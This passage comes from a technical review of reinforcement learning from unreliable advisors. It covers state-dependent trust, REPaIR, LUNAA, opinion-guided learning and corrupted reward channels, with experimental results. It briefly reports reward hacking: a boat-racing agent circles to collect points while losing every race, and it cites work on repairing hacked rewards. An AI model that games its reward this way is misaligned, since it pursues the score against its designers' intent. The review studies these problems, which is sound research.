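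Errors that depend on the situation can also be difficult to detect. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines teachers who compare two stretches of behaviour and whose mistakes depend on features such as how similar the two stretches are. The experiments used a leading algorithm for removing mistaken labels, designed for errors that occur at a uniform rate. The algorithm could find feature-dependent mistakes harder to detect than uniform ones because they were correlated with the features.

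### Trust that depends on context

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns from their preferences. The usual measure of a person's reliability is a rationality parameter β. Like λ in Asmar and Kochenderfer's model, β is 0 for someone who chooses at random and rises with reliability. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the common model gives each annotator one β for all contexts, although some newer work lets β vary with the type of context or with characteristics of the annotator.

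*The Expertise Problem* (2022) proposed a more general model in which β is a function of the two behaviours being compared, so a teacher can be reliable in one region of the state space and unreliable in another. The agent then has to choose both what to ask and whom to ask. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a coarser model, with a separate β for each teacher in each category of question. This makes choosing a teacher tractable, but the analysis assumes the values of β are known, so it does not address how to estimate them.

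Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, compared giving each advisor a single trust weight with giving it a separate weight for each subject. The advisors were language models that answered multiple-choice questions from two tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and gave a probability for each option. Zheng and Zhang set the weights using 20% of the questions in each subject, with known answers. A model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so a confident mistake lowers its weight much more than a hesitant one.

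In a panel of seven models of mixed quality, subject-specific weights raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.3% on MMLU and from 87.0% to 87.8% on MMLU-Pro. In a panel of three strong models, they raised it from 86.9% to 88.0% on MMLU-Pro but made almost no difference on MMLU, where the single weight was slightly better. In the mixed panel, subject-specific weights based only on the share of correct answers reached 92.7% on MMLU and 85.3% on MMLU-Pro, which was worse than a single weight based on probabilities. The choice of reliability measure therefore mattered about as much as letting reliability vary by subject. These advisors were easier to assess than most, because every question came with a subject label and some came with answers, while a reinforcement learner has to work out both for itself.

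Experiments on state-dependent trust need a comparison of this kind because an agent can also gain by taking less advice. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an agent that could ask a language model what to do. On both tasks in the main comparison, an agent that asked at every step did significantly worse than one that never asked, because the model's mistakes overrode an improving policy. On the GoToObj task, a controller that decided in each state whether to ask did better than never asking. But a schedule that only limited the number of calls also did better than never asking, so the experiment does not show that the controller gained anything by choosing the right states.

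An agent can also learn directly whose opinion to follow, without estimating accuracy. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), a learner receives a description of the situation and the team members' opinions, and it learns which opinion leads to the most reward in that situation. It still has to see enough outcomes in each kind of situation, so the designer must still choose whether it learns for each state or for each region.

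### Asking advisors where they are competent

The methods so far infer an advisor's competence from her mistakes. Advisors can instead state how certain they are, which requires no checked labels. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, developed such a method and tested it on Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. Before training, the advisor rates some squares on a scale from −2 (a hole, for instance) to +2 (the goal).

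The method turns each rating into three numbers that add up to 1: belief b that the square is good, disbelief d and uncertainty u. A rating of −2 with u = 0.5 becomes b = 0, d = 0.5 and u = 0.5. Because people find it hard to put a number on their own uncertainty, Dagenais and David recommend calculating u from distance. In their example, the advisor stands in one corner of the grid, and u rises in proportion to the number of steps between her and the square she is rating, from 0 at her own position to 1 in the opposite corner. Distance could also be non-physical, such as how far a question lies from someone's field.

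The agent then combines the opinion with its own policy, and changes the probability of each move that leads into the rated square. Dagenais and David use a rule called belief constraint fusion. When the agent's own policy carries no uncertainty, as in their method, the rule simplifies to

new odds of the move = old odds × (b + u) / (d + u)

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of four moves, and the advisor rates the square below the agent −2 with u = 0.5. The odds of moving down fall from 1:3 to 1:6, so its probability drops to 0.143. After the agent rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1, moving down has a probability of 0.16 and each of the other moves has 0.28. With u = 1, the odds would be multiplied by 1, so the advisor's opinion would have no effect.

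This is close to policy shaping. A rating of −2 or +2 has the same effect on the odds as a single "wrong" or "right" label from an advisor with accuracy 1 / (1 + u). An uncertainty of 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.67. Declared uncertainty therefore acts as a C(s) that cannot fall below 0.5. An advisor can declare that she knows nothing about a square, but the method cannot represent the advisor in the example, whose approval in new states is evidence against an action. At the other extreme, a rating of −2 with u = 0 reduces the probability of the move to zero before the agent has tried it.

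Dagenais and David tested the method on a 12 × 12 Frozen Lake grid with holes in about a fifth of the squares. They gave the advice once, trained the agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 30 runs. The only reward was 1 point for reaching the goal, so the total reward is the number of successful episodes. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), they rebuilt the system for software engineering, where an agent learns sequences of automatic changes to a design, and tested it on Frozen Lake again. The table shows the results when one person rated 10% of the squares.

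| Uncertainty of the advice | Successful episodes, 2024 | Successful episodes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,908 | 9,768 |
| 0.2 | 8,608 | 8,538 |
| 0.4 | 4,727 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 2,738 | 3,489 |
| 0.8 | 1,908 | 1,126 |
| No advice | 607 | 698 |

In the 2025 paper's tests, the gain over an agent without advice was statistically significant up to an uncertainty of 0.4 but not from 0.6 upwards, even though the average at 0.6 was five times as high. This suggests that the runs differed a great deal.

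These results are weak evidence about state-dependent competence, because each run used the same u for every square. The advice was also good throughout. In the 2025 experiment, the advisor was one of the researchers, who knew the whole map. Uncertainty could only weaken correct advice, so it is not surprising that the agent did worse as u increased.

In 2024, Dagenais and David also ran a version with two advisors, in which the declared uncertainty u varied between squares. Each advisor rated 10% of the squares and was less certain about squares farther from their own corner. The agent succeeded in 7,552 episodes with advisors at the start and the goal, and in 4,925 with advisors in the other two corners. Dagenais and David attribute the difference to the first pair's more certain advice around the start, the goal and the path between them. But they did not compare either pair with advisors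 who gave the same ratings at one uniform level of uncertainty. They also modelled partial knowledge by having the advisors leave out distant squares rather than rate them wrongly. The experiment therefore does not test whether declaring uncertainty protects the agent from bad advice, which is the main reason for declaring it.

Distance also covers only one kind of competence. Dagenais and David distinguish situational expertise, such as knowing the nearby squares, from domain-specific expertise, such as recognising holes well but not goals. An advisor with domain-specific expertise could be reliable about a hole across the lake and wrong about a goal next to her.

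When the advisor is a program, the agent can measure the advisor's uncertainty instead of asking for it. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024) runs a fine-tuned language model several times on the same situation, each time with a random selection of its artificial neurons switched off, and averages the probabilities the model gives each action. It uses the entropy of the average, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over many actions, as the advice's uncertainty.

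Declared and measured uncertainty both fail when an advisor is confidently wrong. The driving instructor who sounds as sure on ice as on dry streets would declare a low u on both, and a language model that gives the same wrong answer in every run has low entropy. Zheng and Zhang's weights are based on comparing stated confidence with known answers, so they would penalise such advisors, but for the instructor those answers would have to come from lessons on ice.

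## Judging feedback by the reward that followed

Recording how each icy lesson ended would reveal the driving instructor's mistakes on ice. A reinforcement learner can check its own advisor in the same way, because every episode ends with a total reward, or return. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) does this with an algorithm called REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources). For each state and action, REPaIR keeps, discards or inverts the advisor's evaluative feedback, depending on the returns of the episodes that included the action.

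The researchers describe the problem as an imperfect-feedback Markov decision process, which adds two functions to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards. F*(s, a) is the correct feedback, which rates actions higher the better they are under the optimal policy. F(s, a) is the feedback that the advisor actually gives. A corruption function Γ turns one into the other:

F(s, a) = Γ(F*(s, a))

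The corruption can differ between states. For example, a teacher who doesn't know a robot arm's joint limits may approve of impossible movements near those limits but judge all other movements correctly. REPaIR estimates the inverse of Γ to recover the correct label from the given one.

### The best return as a check

During an episode, the agent stores each state it visits, the action it takes there and the label it receives. When the episode ends, the agent looks up the highest return it has recorded for each of these combinations and replaces it if the new return is higher. It then rescales the recorded return R, using the lowest and highest entries in the whole record:

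x = (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The trust weight is x for a "right" label and 1 − x for a "wrong" one. The agent keeps the label if its weight reaches an upper threshold, inverts it if the weight is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise.

The simulated task was to put four objects into one bin and two into another, moving one object at a time. The reward is −1 for each move, 100 for ending the task with the correct arrangement, and −10 for ending it with any other arrangement. An episode that reaches 100 moves ends with a reward of −10. Returns therefore range from −110 to 94.

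Suppose the entries in the record run from −110 to 93 and the best episode with a certain action returned 88. Then x is 198/203, or 0.975. A "right" label on this action has a weight of 0.975, and a "wrong" label has a weight of 0.025. The researchers set the policy-shaping thresholds at 0.05 and 0.35, so the agent keeps the "right" label but inverts the "wrong" one and counts it as approval. The table shows what happens to labels on actions with other best returns.

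| Best return with the action | "Right" label | "Wrong" label |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0.975, kept | 0.025, inverted |
| 50 | 0.79, kept | 0.21, discarded |
| −10 | 0.49, kept | 0.51, kept |
| −60 | 0.25, discarded | 0.75, kept |
| −105 | 0.025, inverted | 0.975, kept |

Ending the task immediately, with both bins empty, always returns −10. The agent keeps whichever label the advisor gives that action, so it does not correct a mistaken approval. It inverts a mistaken approval only if the best return is about −100 or lower, which takes about 90 moves without success in this task, whereas one good episode is enough to invert mistaken criticism.

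The trust weight is a rescaled return, not an estimate of accuracy. In policy shaping, it changes the accuracy C assumed for a label. If C = 0.8, discarding a label is equivalent to setting C to 0.5, and inverting it is equivalent to setting C to 0.2.

### Why the reward has to be correct

REPaIR assumes the reward is correct and uses it to judge the advisor. If the reward is wrong, the method turns good advice into bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same targets, earning a high reward but losing every race. With REPaIR, the circling episodes would have the highest returns on record, so the agent would convert an advisor's "wrong" labels on circling into approval.

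Kessler Faulkner and colleagues adapted their decision process from one by Everitt and colleagues, in which the corruption function applies to the reward. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment. They proved that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible regret.

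The proof pairs each world with its mirror image. For example, a house robot has a reward sensor that reads 1 when the robot stands in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. In one world the sensor is correct. In the mirror world the shower is worth 0 and the cake 1, but a faulty sensor gives the same readings. The robot has the same experience in both worlds, however long it runs, so it can't tell them apart and behaves the same way in both. If it stands in the shower for 100 steps, it earns a true reward of 100 in the first world and 0 in the second. However it divides those steps between the shower and baking, its totals in the two worlds add up to 100.

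Without a reward, an agent can't distinguish an advisor who is always right about one task from an advisor who is always wrong about the opposite task, because both give the same labels. With a correct reward, the agent can tell which of the two it has.

A reward that is correct in most states may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments in which the agent can reach every state, many states have high rewards, and at most two states report a false reward. They showed that even an agent that uses the reported rewards only as evidence about the true ones can lose almost all of the achievable reward in the worst case, because it doesn't know which states report false rewards.

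An agent can escape this problem if it can observe a state's reward from other states. If at most q states distort what the agent observes, it can determine a state's reward by majority vote over observations from more than 2q different states. This works for a sensor that fails when the robot is in certain places, but it would not work for an advisor who misunderstands the state she is judging, because she would repeat the mistake wherever the robot stood. Everitt and colleagues also expect that errors by irrational supervisors need different assumptions.

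The agent can also correct the reward if it knows how the errors arise. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues, who showed how to use an estimate of the corruption to build an unbiased estimate of the reward. For example, if the true reward is 0 or 1 and the sensor flips it 20% of the time, (reading − 0.2) / 0.6 equals the true reward on average. But the agent needs a way to estimate the error rate.

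With several advisors and no reward, an agent can only side with the majority. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers who compare two stretches of behaviour. Its algorithm learns a reward function and a trust value for each teacher. The trust value is positive for a reliable teacher, near zero for a random one and negative for one whose preferences the algorithm should invert. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot show which version is right. In simulations, the algorithm found the correct version in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one who tended to prefer the worse behaviour, but in none of the runs with one reliable teacher and three who tended to prefer the worse behaviour.

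When the fourth teacher reversed her preferences only some of the time, her trust value ended near zero or slightly above it. A teacher who was systematically wrong in certain states would probably also get a middling value, because each teacher has one value for the whole task. REPaIR can invert her labels in some states and keep them in others, but it needs the reward to do so.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues argue that a correct reward is easy to write if it is sparse, with positive values only at goals and negative ones at states to avoid. The boat race shows that a designer can still choose the wrong goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) assumes instead that hand-written rewards often fail to match what people want, and uses human feedback to correct them.

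### One good episode clears an action

The record keeps the best return for an action, not the average. This helps early in training, when the agent plays badly. Suppose the agent places its first object correctly in ten episodes but fails later in nine of them. The average return for that first move would be low because of the later mistakes, but the best return shows that the move can lead to success.

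The same rule also treats bad actions as good. Suppose an action returns 90 one time in twenty and −100 otherwise, for an average of −90.5. The chance of at least one lucky episode is 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. After one lucky episode, with the record from the example, x is 0.985 and the agent inverts every correct "wrong" label on the action, and later failures cannot lower the record.

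This can happen even without chance. Placing a fifth object in the first bin and taking it out again loses 2 points, so an otherwise perfect episode returns 92 instead of 94. If the advisor correctly labels the wasteful move "wrong", the label gets a weight of about 0.01, and an agent that uses policy shaping treats it as approval. REPaIR can recognise actions that ruin an episode, but it rates actions that only waste a little time almost as highly as the best ones.

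In *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), Blundell, Uria and colleagues used a similar record to play video games. It stored the highest return the agent had obtained after taking each action in each state. They warn that the record is unsuitable for tasks that involve chance, because a stored value can never decrease. In their preliminary experiments, storing the latest return instead performed worse. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) added noise to the rewards and transitions of several control tasks. Blundell and colleagues' method learned quickly on a noisy pole-balancing task but could not solve it, and it failed to learn on harder tasks. A rule that averaged returns converged to the true value despite noisy rewards. The sorting task that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues simulated had no randomness in its transitions or rewards, so their results don't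 show how much lucky episodes would harm REPaIR.

### Simulated advisors who are wrong in some states

The researchers combined REPaIR with three algorithms that use feedback only to choose actions, so mistaken labels could not directly change the reward or the learned values. One was policy shaping. The other two, from Knox and Stone, were TAMER-P, which follows the feedback with probability p, and TAMER-W, which adds the feedback, weighted by w, to the agent's values when choosing actions.

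A program gave correct labels in a randomly chosen 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the states and incorrect labels in the rest. Each algorithm ran without REPaIR at ten settings of its trust parameter (C, p or w) between 0 and 1, and with REPaIR at a fixed setting of 0.8. Each method's score was its total reward, averaged over 30 trials of 100 episodes. The table shows how many of the ten settings did significantly worse than the version with REPaIR, about the same, and significantly better, in that order.

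| States with correct labels | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 1 | 6 / 4 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 / 3 |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that REPaIR matched or beat most settings at five of the six levels for each TAMER algorithm and at all six for policy shaping. However, it was significantly better than more than half of the settings at only three levels for each algorithm.

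When every label was correct, REPaIR did significantly worse than five of the TAMER-P settings and six of the TAMER-W settings. An agent that trusts a perfect advisor can use every label, while REPaIR discards some and may invert others. With the same perfect feedback, REPaIR beat six of the ten policy shaping settings. Five of those ten had C below 0.5, which made the agent reverse correct labels, and they probably account for most of the six wins.

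The TAMER algorithms were also weaker than they needed to be. Knox and Stone's decay schedule would take p from 0.8 to about 0.11 in 100 episodes. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues reduced p by only 0.01% per episode, which leaves it at 0.79 after 100 episodes. Their TAMER agents therefore kept following bad feedback throughout training, which increased REPaIR's advantage at low accuracy.

A Q-learner that ignored the advisor is a more demanding comparison. Policy shaping and TAMER-W, each combined with REPaIR, significantly outperformed it when labels were correct in at least 60% of states, and TAMER-P with REPaIR did so at 80% and 100%. None of them outperformed it at 40% or below. At 40%, REPaIR beat all ten settings of both policy shaping and TAMER-W, but an agent without an advisor would have done at least about as well.

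At 0%, the agent could have learned from the advisor by inverting every label, but REPaIR did not benefit. One likely reason is that the agent can invert a mistaken "wrong" label only after an episode with that action has gone well, and by then its own values have begun to reflect the same success. Another is that it rarely inverts mistaken approvals, as the −10 row in the earlier table shows.

The thresholds also need tuning. The researchers say the right values depend on the task and the algorithm, and they chose separate pairs for each algorithm, such as 0.05 and 0.85 for TAMER-P and 0 and 0.95 for TAMER-W. They argue that tuning them is easier than tuning the trust parameter, because the thresholds don't depend on how accurate the advisor is.

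### A camera that loses sight of the cup

The researchers also tested REPaIR on a robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup on a table. The gripper moved over a 4 × 4 grid, and the reward was 100 for a successful grasp, −10 for a failed grasp or for using up 16 actions, and −1 for any other action. The robot could check the reward reliably because the gripper closes fully only when it is empty.

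The advisor was a camera system that labelled a move "right" if it brought the gripper closer to the detected cup, and "wrong" otherwise. It made more mistakes in some places than in others. In initial tests, the gripper completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of the grid squares and partly blocked it in another eighth. When this happened, the system could label a move towards the cup "wrong".

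Policy shaping with REPaIR scored 1,788 over 40 episodes, averaged across five runs. Without REPaIR, it scored 1,680 with C at 0.8 and 1,027 with C at 0.2. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). REPaIR's lead over the better setting was less than three points per episode, and the experiment did not include a robot that learned without the camera. The experiment shows that a robot can learn with REPaIR on real hardware, but it provides little evidence that REPaIR helps.

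### Extensions and related methods

REPaIR stores a separate record for every state and action, so it has no data on states the agent has not visited. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues suggest extending it to continuous states and transferring patterns of error between similar states. Blundell and colleagues faced the same problem with their record. In five Atari games, 10% to 60% of the situations the agent met were exact repeats, but in a three-dimensional maze fewer than 0.1% were. They estimated the value of an unfamiliar state by averaging the entries of its nearest neighbours, 50 of them in the maze. A similar average could extend REPaIR's trust weights to unvisited states, but it could also spread the effect of one lucky episode to neighbouring states.

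Other methods judge feedback more coarsely. *M3HF* (2025) trains several agents together using human feedback of mixed quality, and counts a round of feedback as beneficial if performance improves after it. An advisor who gave good instructions for one part of the task and bad ones for another would get a single judgment for the whole round.

Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed more directly from REPaIR. Their algorithm, LUNAA, applies the rescaled best return to action advice and uses this measure, called "retrospective optimality", as one of several signals for setting trust in each state.

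## Trust in action advice, state by state

LUNAA, short for "learning from unreliable action advice", is an algorithm for learning from advisors who recommend good actions in most states and bad ones in a few. Scherf and colleagues gave the agent a separate trust weight for each recommended action in each state. The agent learns by tabular Q-learning, and advice affects only which action it takes.

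### Remembering what the advisor recommends

People tend to give less advice as training goes on, so the agent builds a model of the advisor that can replace her when she is silent. The model is a table H(s, a) that starts at zero. Each time she recommends action a in state s, the agent updates one entry:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + min(0.1, b)

Here b is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how certain she seemed. When she is silent, the agent treats the action with the highest H as her likely recommendation. Scherf and colleagues wanted this formula to give more weight to confident advice, but the cap of 0.1 removes most of the difference. A recommendation with b = 0.2 adds as much to the table as one with b = 1. The table is therefore close to a plain count, and the agent must rely on the trust weight to separate good advice from bad.

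### Three signals of bad advice

The trust weight combines three signals. One is repeat agreement, which measures how often the advisor has given the same advice in the same state. (Scherf and colleagues call it "consistency", but it is not the accuracy C of policy shaping.) The agent stores the last ten recommendations for each state and calculates

agreement = max(0, (share of recommendations for this action − 0.5) / 0.5)

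If eight of ten stored recommendations are for the same action, that action's agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. An action with half the recommendations or fewer gets 0. If an advisor picks at random among three wrong actions, every action will have an agreement of 0 about 77% of the time once the history is full. Agreement is least informative at the start, because a single recommendation always has an agreement of 1.

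Agreement underrates an advisor who makes random errors. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and spreads her mistakes evenly over three other actions. If she recommends one action seven times and each of the others once, then by Bayes' rule the first is about 100,000 times as likely to be right as any other, but its agreement is only 0.4. An advisor who alternates between two equally good routes gets an agreement of 0 for both. If an advisor corrects herself after three wrong recommendations in a state, her new advice has an agreement of 0 until she has given it four times.

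The second signal is retrospective optimality, the rescaled best return that LUNAA borrows from REPaIR. It falls when every episode with the advised action has had a low return compared with the rest of the record. On the six-square floor, where moves carry no penalty, it would not detect an advisor who always recommends "down" in square B. The detour still ends with a total reward of 10, so "down" has an optimality of 1. Its agreement is also 1 because she always gives the same advice.

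The algorithm as printed can also credit advice that the agent rejected, because the agent adds each recommendation to the episode's record before deciding whether to reject it. If the agent rejects "up", moves right instead and reaches the goal, the record credits "up" with the successful return.

The third signal is the advisor's own behavior. People often hesitate when they are unsure, so the agent measures the time between the moment when the options appear on a screen and the moment when she chooses one. It converts this response time into a certainty between 0 and 1:

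certainty = 1 − (response time − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold)

Times below the lower threshold give a certainty of 1, and times above the upper threshold give a certainty of 0. Software that tracks facial muscles gives a second certainty, which falls as the face moves more between video frames. The agent combines the two numbers and keeps a running average for each state and action. Unlike the other signals, this one can reveal bad advice in the first episode.

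The trust weight is the smallest of the three signals. If agreement is 0.6, optimality is 0.82 and the advisor seems fully certain, the trust weight is 0.6. Scherf and colleagues chose this rule to be conservative, since one low signal is enough to lower the agent's trust in the advice, but it also causes more false alarms. If each signal wrongly dropped for 5% of good recommendations, independently of the others, at least one would drop for 14% of them. Unlike REPaIR, which can invert labels, this rule can at most make the agent ignore the advice, because the lowest possible trust weight is 0.

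### From a trust weight to an action

The agent also has a self-confidence parameter like the one in Koert, Kircher and colleagues' sorting experiment. It stays at 0 until a chosen episode and then rises in a straight line to 1. The agent then calculates, for each state,

β(s) = max(1 − trust weight, self-confidence)

When the advisor is silent, the agent acts on its own policy with probability β(s) and otherwise takes the action with the highest H. If it has no advice for a state, it uses only its own policy. The printed paper is inconsistent about the probability of following advice. One equation uses β(s), which would make the agent follow advice most often where it trusts the advisor least. The step-by-step algorithm uses 1 − β(s), which fits the rest of the paper.

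The probability of following advice is therefore the smaller of the trust weight and 1 minus self-confidence. The table shows this probability for three trust weights.

| Self-confidence | Trust weight 1.0 | Trust weight 0.6 | Trust weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the agent's self-confidence rises, it stops treating advice differently from state to state. Halfway through the rise, it treats advice with a weight of 0.6 the same as perfectly trusted advice. State-dependent trust therefore matters most in early episodes, when the agent has the least evidence for setting it.

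The agent applies the same formula to live advice. It rejects a recommendation with probability β(s) and follows its own policy instead. With a trust weight of 0.6 early in training, the agent follows the advisor's recommendation about six times in ten.

### One bad state in a gridworld

Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA with a simulated advisor on a 4 × 5 grid. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for stepping into a fire, and −1 for every other move. An episode ends after 15 moves at the latest. The advisor gave advice during the first 20 episodes and was right everywhere except in one square. There it either recommended a random wrong move each time or always recommended "up", which was also wrong.

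An agent that used the advisor's recommendations without questioning them learned quickly when all the advice was right, but failed to learn when the advice was randomly wrong in one square out of twenty. The researchers compared LUNAA with an agent that learned alone and with a time-based agent, which had the same rising self-confidence but trusted the advisor equally in every state. They ran each experiment 100 times.

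When the bad advice varied, which repeat agreement can detect, LUNAA with agreement and optimality learned significantly faster than both other agents. When the bad advice was always "up", LUNAA did no better than the time-based agent (p = 0.605), and both learned significantly more slowly than the agent without an advisor. Agreement stays at 1 when the error is systematic, so only optimality can lower the trust weight.

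Optimality is a weak defense against bad advice on this grid. Suppose the advised move has only ever led to running out of time, with a return of about −15. If another episode has ended in the fire at once (−100) and the best has reached the goal in six moves (95), the bad move's optimality is (−15 + 100) / (95 + 100), or about 0.44. The agent would still follow the advice up to 44% of the time. Without the fire episode, the bad move's optimality would be 0, so a single disaster raises the scores of lesser failures. The algorithm as printed also stops updating optimality once the advisor stops giving advice, which on this grid was after episode 20. After that, the agent would stop following the bad advice only if its self-confidence rose.

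Behavioral cues were meant to fill this gap. In the simulation, the advisor's apparent certainty was between 0.8 and 1 when she was right and between 0 and 0.2 when she was wrong, with a 5% chance of an error in either direction. With this third signal, LUNAA learned significantly faster than every other agent, including the one without an advisor, even though the bad advice was always "up". It was also less sensitive than the time-based agent to the start and slope of self-confidence, and it beat the agent without an advisor at every setting tested.

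They then made the cues less reliable. LUNAA still learned faster than an agent without an advisor when the advisor seemed uncertain about half of her correct advice, but it learned more slowly when she seemed certain about half of her wrong advice. False certainty does more harm because it raises the average certainty of wrong advice from about 0.14 with 5% errors to 0.5 with 50% false certainty, so the agent follows bad advice up to half the time. False uncertainty only makes the agent fall back on its own policy more often, which slows its learning somewhat.

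These simulations assumed that the advisor tends to be unsure when she is wrong. Whether that is true depends on why she makes mistakes, and finding out requires experiments with people.

### People who are wrong and quick to answer

Scherf and colleagues asked 28 people to help a robot arm sort objects into boxes. Most had little experience with robots, and 16 had encountered one at most once. Participants chose the robot's next action on a tablet. The robot earned 10 points for each object it sorted correctly and lost 10 for each it sorted incorrectly. The correct box always depended on the object's weight, which the robot could sense by lifting it.

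In the first task, the objects were blue or orange and the boxes had matching colored labels, but color had nothing to do with the correct box. Participants received no feedback on the results. The second task was the same, except that they learned after each episode whether the object was in the right box. In the third task, they knew to sort by weight into boxes labeled light, medium and heavy, but didn't know the weight limits between the boxes. They practiced with containers full of feathers or full of stones. Later they also had to sort unfamiliar containers, such as one with a mixture of feathers and stones or one with screws.

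As intended, the participants' errors depended on the state. In all three tasks, a larger share of their advice was wrong when they chose a box than when they told the robot to go to an object or grasp it. To test whether LUNAA could exploit this, the researchers replayed the advice from the first eight episodes of the two color tasks to simulated learners and let each continue from there. The test used only agreement and optimality. LUNAA learned significantly faster than the time-based agent, with a median of 4.6 compared with 5.3 (presumably episodes to convergence). It also learned faster than an agent without advice.

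This success seems to contradict the gridworld result, because sorting by color is a systematic error. It probably occurred because the robot's states did not include color. They recorded only the gripper's position and whether it held nothing, a light object or a heavy one. Some heavy objects were blue and others orange, so a participant who sent every blue object to the blue box would give conflicting advice in the state "holding a heavy object". If the heavy objects were split evenly between the two colors, agreement would be 0. Agreement can detect this inconsistency even though the participant followed a systematic rule. If all the heavy objects had been one color and the labels had pointed to the wrong box, agreement would have been 1.

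People took longer to respond when they were unsure, but not always when they were wrong. In the color task without feedback, participants took a median of 1.60 seconds to choose a box and 1.81 seconds for the other steps. They were often wrong about the boxes but had no reason to doubt themselves, so an agent that treated hesitation as a sign of bad advice would have trusted their worst advice slightly more than the rest. Once they received feedback, they took significantly longer over the boxes than over the other steps.

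In the weight task, participants acting as advisors took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object, compared with 1.17 seconds for an object they knew from practice and 1.27 seconds for the other steps. This is the study's clearest evidence that people hesitate in states where they lack knowledge. However, the analysis did not compare correct advice with incorrect advice, and Scherf and colleagues warn that uncertain advice is not always wrong.

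The certainty signal was also much weaker than in the simulation. The researchers set the lower threshold at the average response time and the upper one at the longest, which gave box choices for unfamiliar objects a median certainty of 0.83. If certainty were the lowest of the three signals, the robot would reject about 17% of such advice early in training. In the gridworld, the simulated certainty of bad advice was usually between 0 and 0.2, so the agent rejected at least 80% of it.

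Facial movement added little. The researchers excluded seven participants whose beards interfered with the measurements. The others' faces moved slightly more during choices about unfamiliar objects than about familiar ones (median 0.03 compared with 0.02), but when the researchers converted movement to a certainty, nearly all advice counted as certain. Averaging the two certainties raised the median for unfamiliar objects from 0.83 to 0.90, making it less useful as a warning.

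The researchers also tried an independent opinion pool, which multiplies the two certainties, multiplies the two corresponding uncertainties, and rescales the two products to add up to 1. If the face gives a certainty of 1, the product of the uncertainties is 0, so the combined certainty is 1 even for someone who hesitated for a long time. This is probably why the rule so often rated uncertain advice as fully certain.

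### A classifier for hesitation

A better detector might combine more signals and learn from data how much each one matters. Scherf, Gasche and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, built one from video and sound recordings of 27 people. Participants judged which of two fruits was heavier, when asked by either a person or a robot, or which of two briefly shown pictures had more white dots. After each of the 2,334 answers, they rated their certainty on a four-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "certain" and "uncertain".

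The researchers trained each classifier on all participants but one and tested it on the person left out. Ten annotators, who watched the recordings without knowing the questions, provided a human comparison. The table shows how often each method matched the participants' own ratings.

| Source of the judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Response time combined with face, gaze, head and speech | 72.5% |
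| Response time alone | 71.3% |
| Human annotators | 69.6% |
| Face, gaze, head and speech without response time | 65.8% |
| Speech alone | 62.5% |
| Gaze alone | 61.2% |
| Head movement alone | 60.3% |
| Face alone | 56.3% |

The combined classifier was significantly more accurate than the annotators, but not significantly more accurate than response time alone, so timing the answers provides most of the benefit of the cameras and microphones. On average, participants took 2.98 seconds over answers they were unsure of and 1.69 seconds over the others.

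The averages hide large differences between people. Response time alone identified one participant's uncertainty with 88.8% accuracy, while the face alone reached only 47.2%, which is worse than chance. For another participant, the face reached 82.0% and response time only 62.9%. The researchers suggest calibrating the classifier to each person. Their method already needs some calibration because it scales each feature by that person's lowest and highest values in the session, which a robot doesn't have when it starts working with a new advisor.

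Participants felt less observed by the robot than by a person (3.15 versus 5.04 on a seven-point scale), and their faces showed less of the movement associated with smiling. Neither response times nor the combined classifier's accuracy differed significantly between the two settings. This is another reason to prefer response time when the advisor is teaching a robot.

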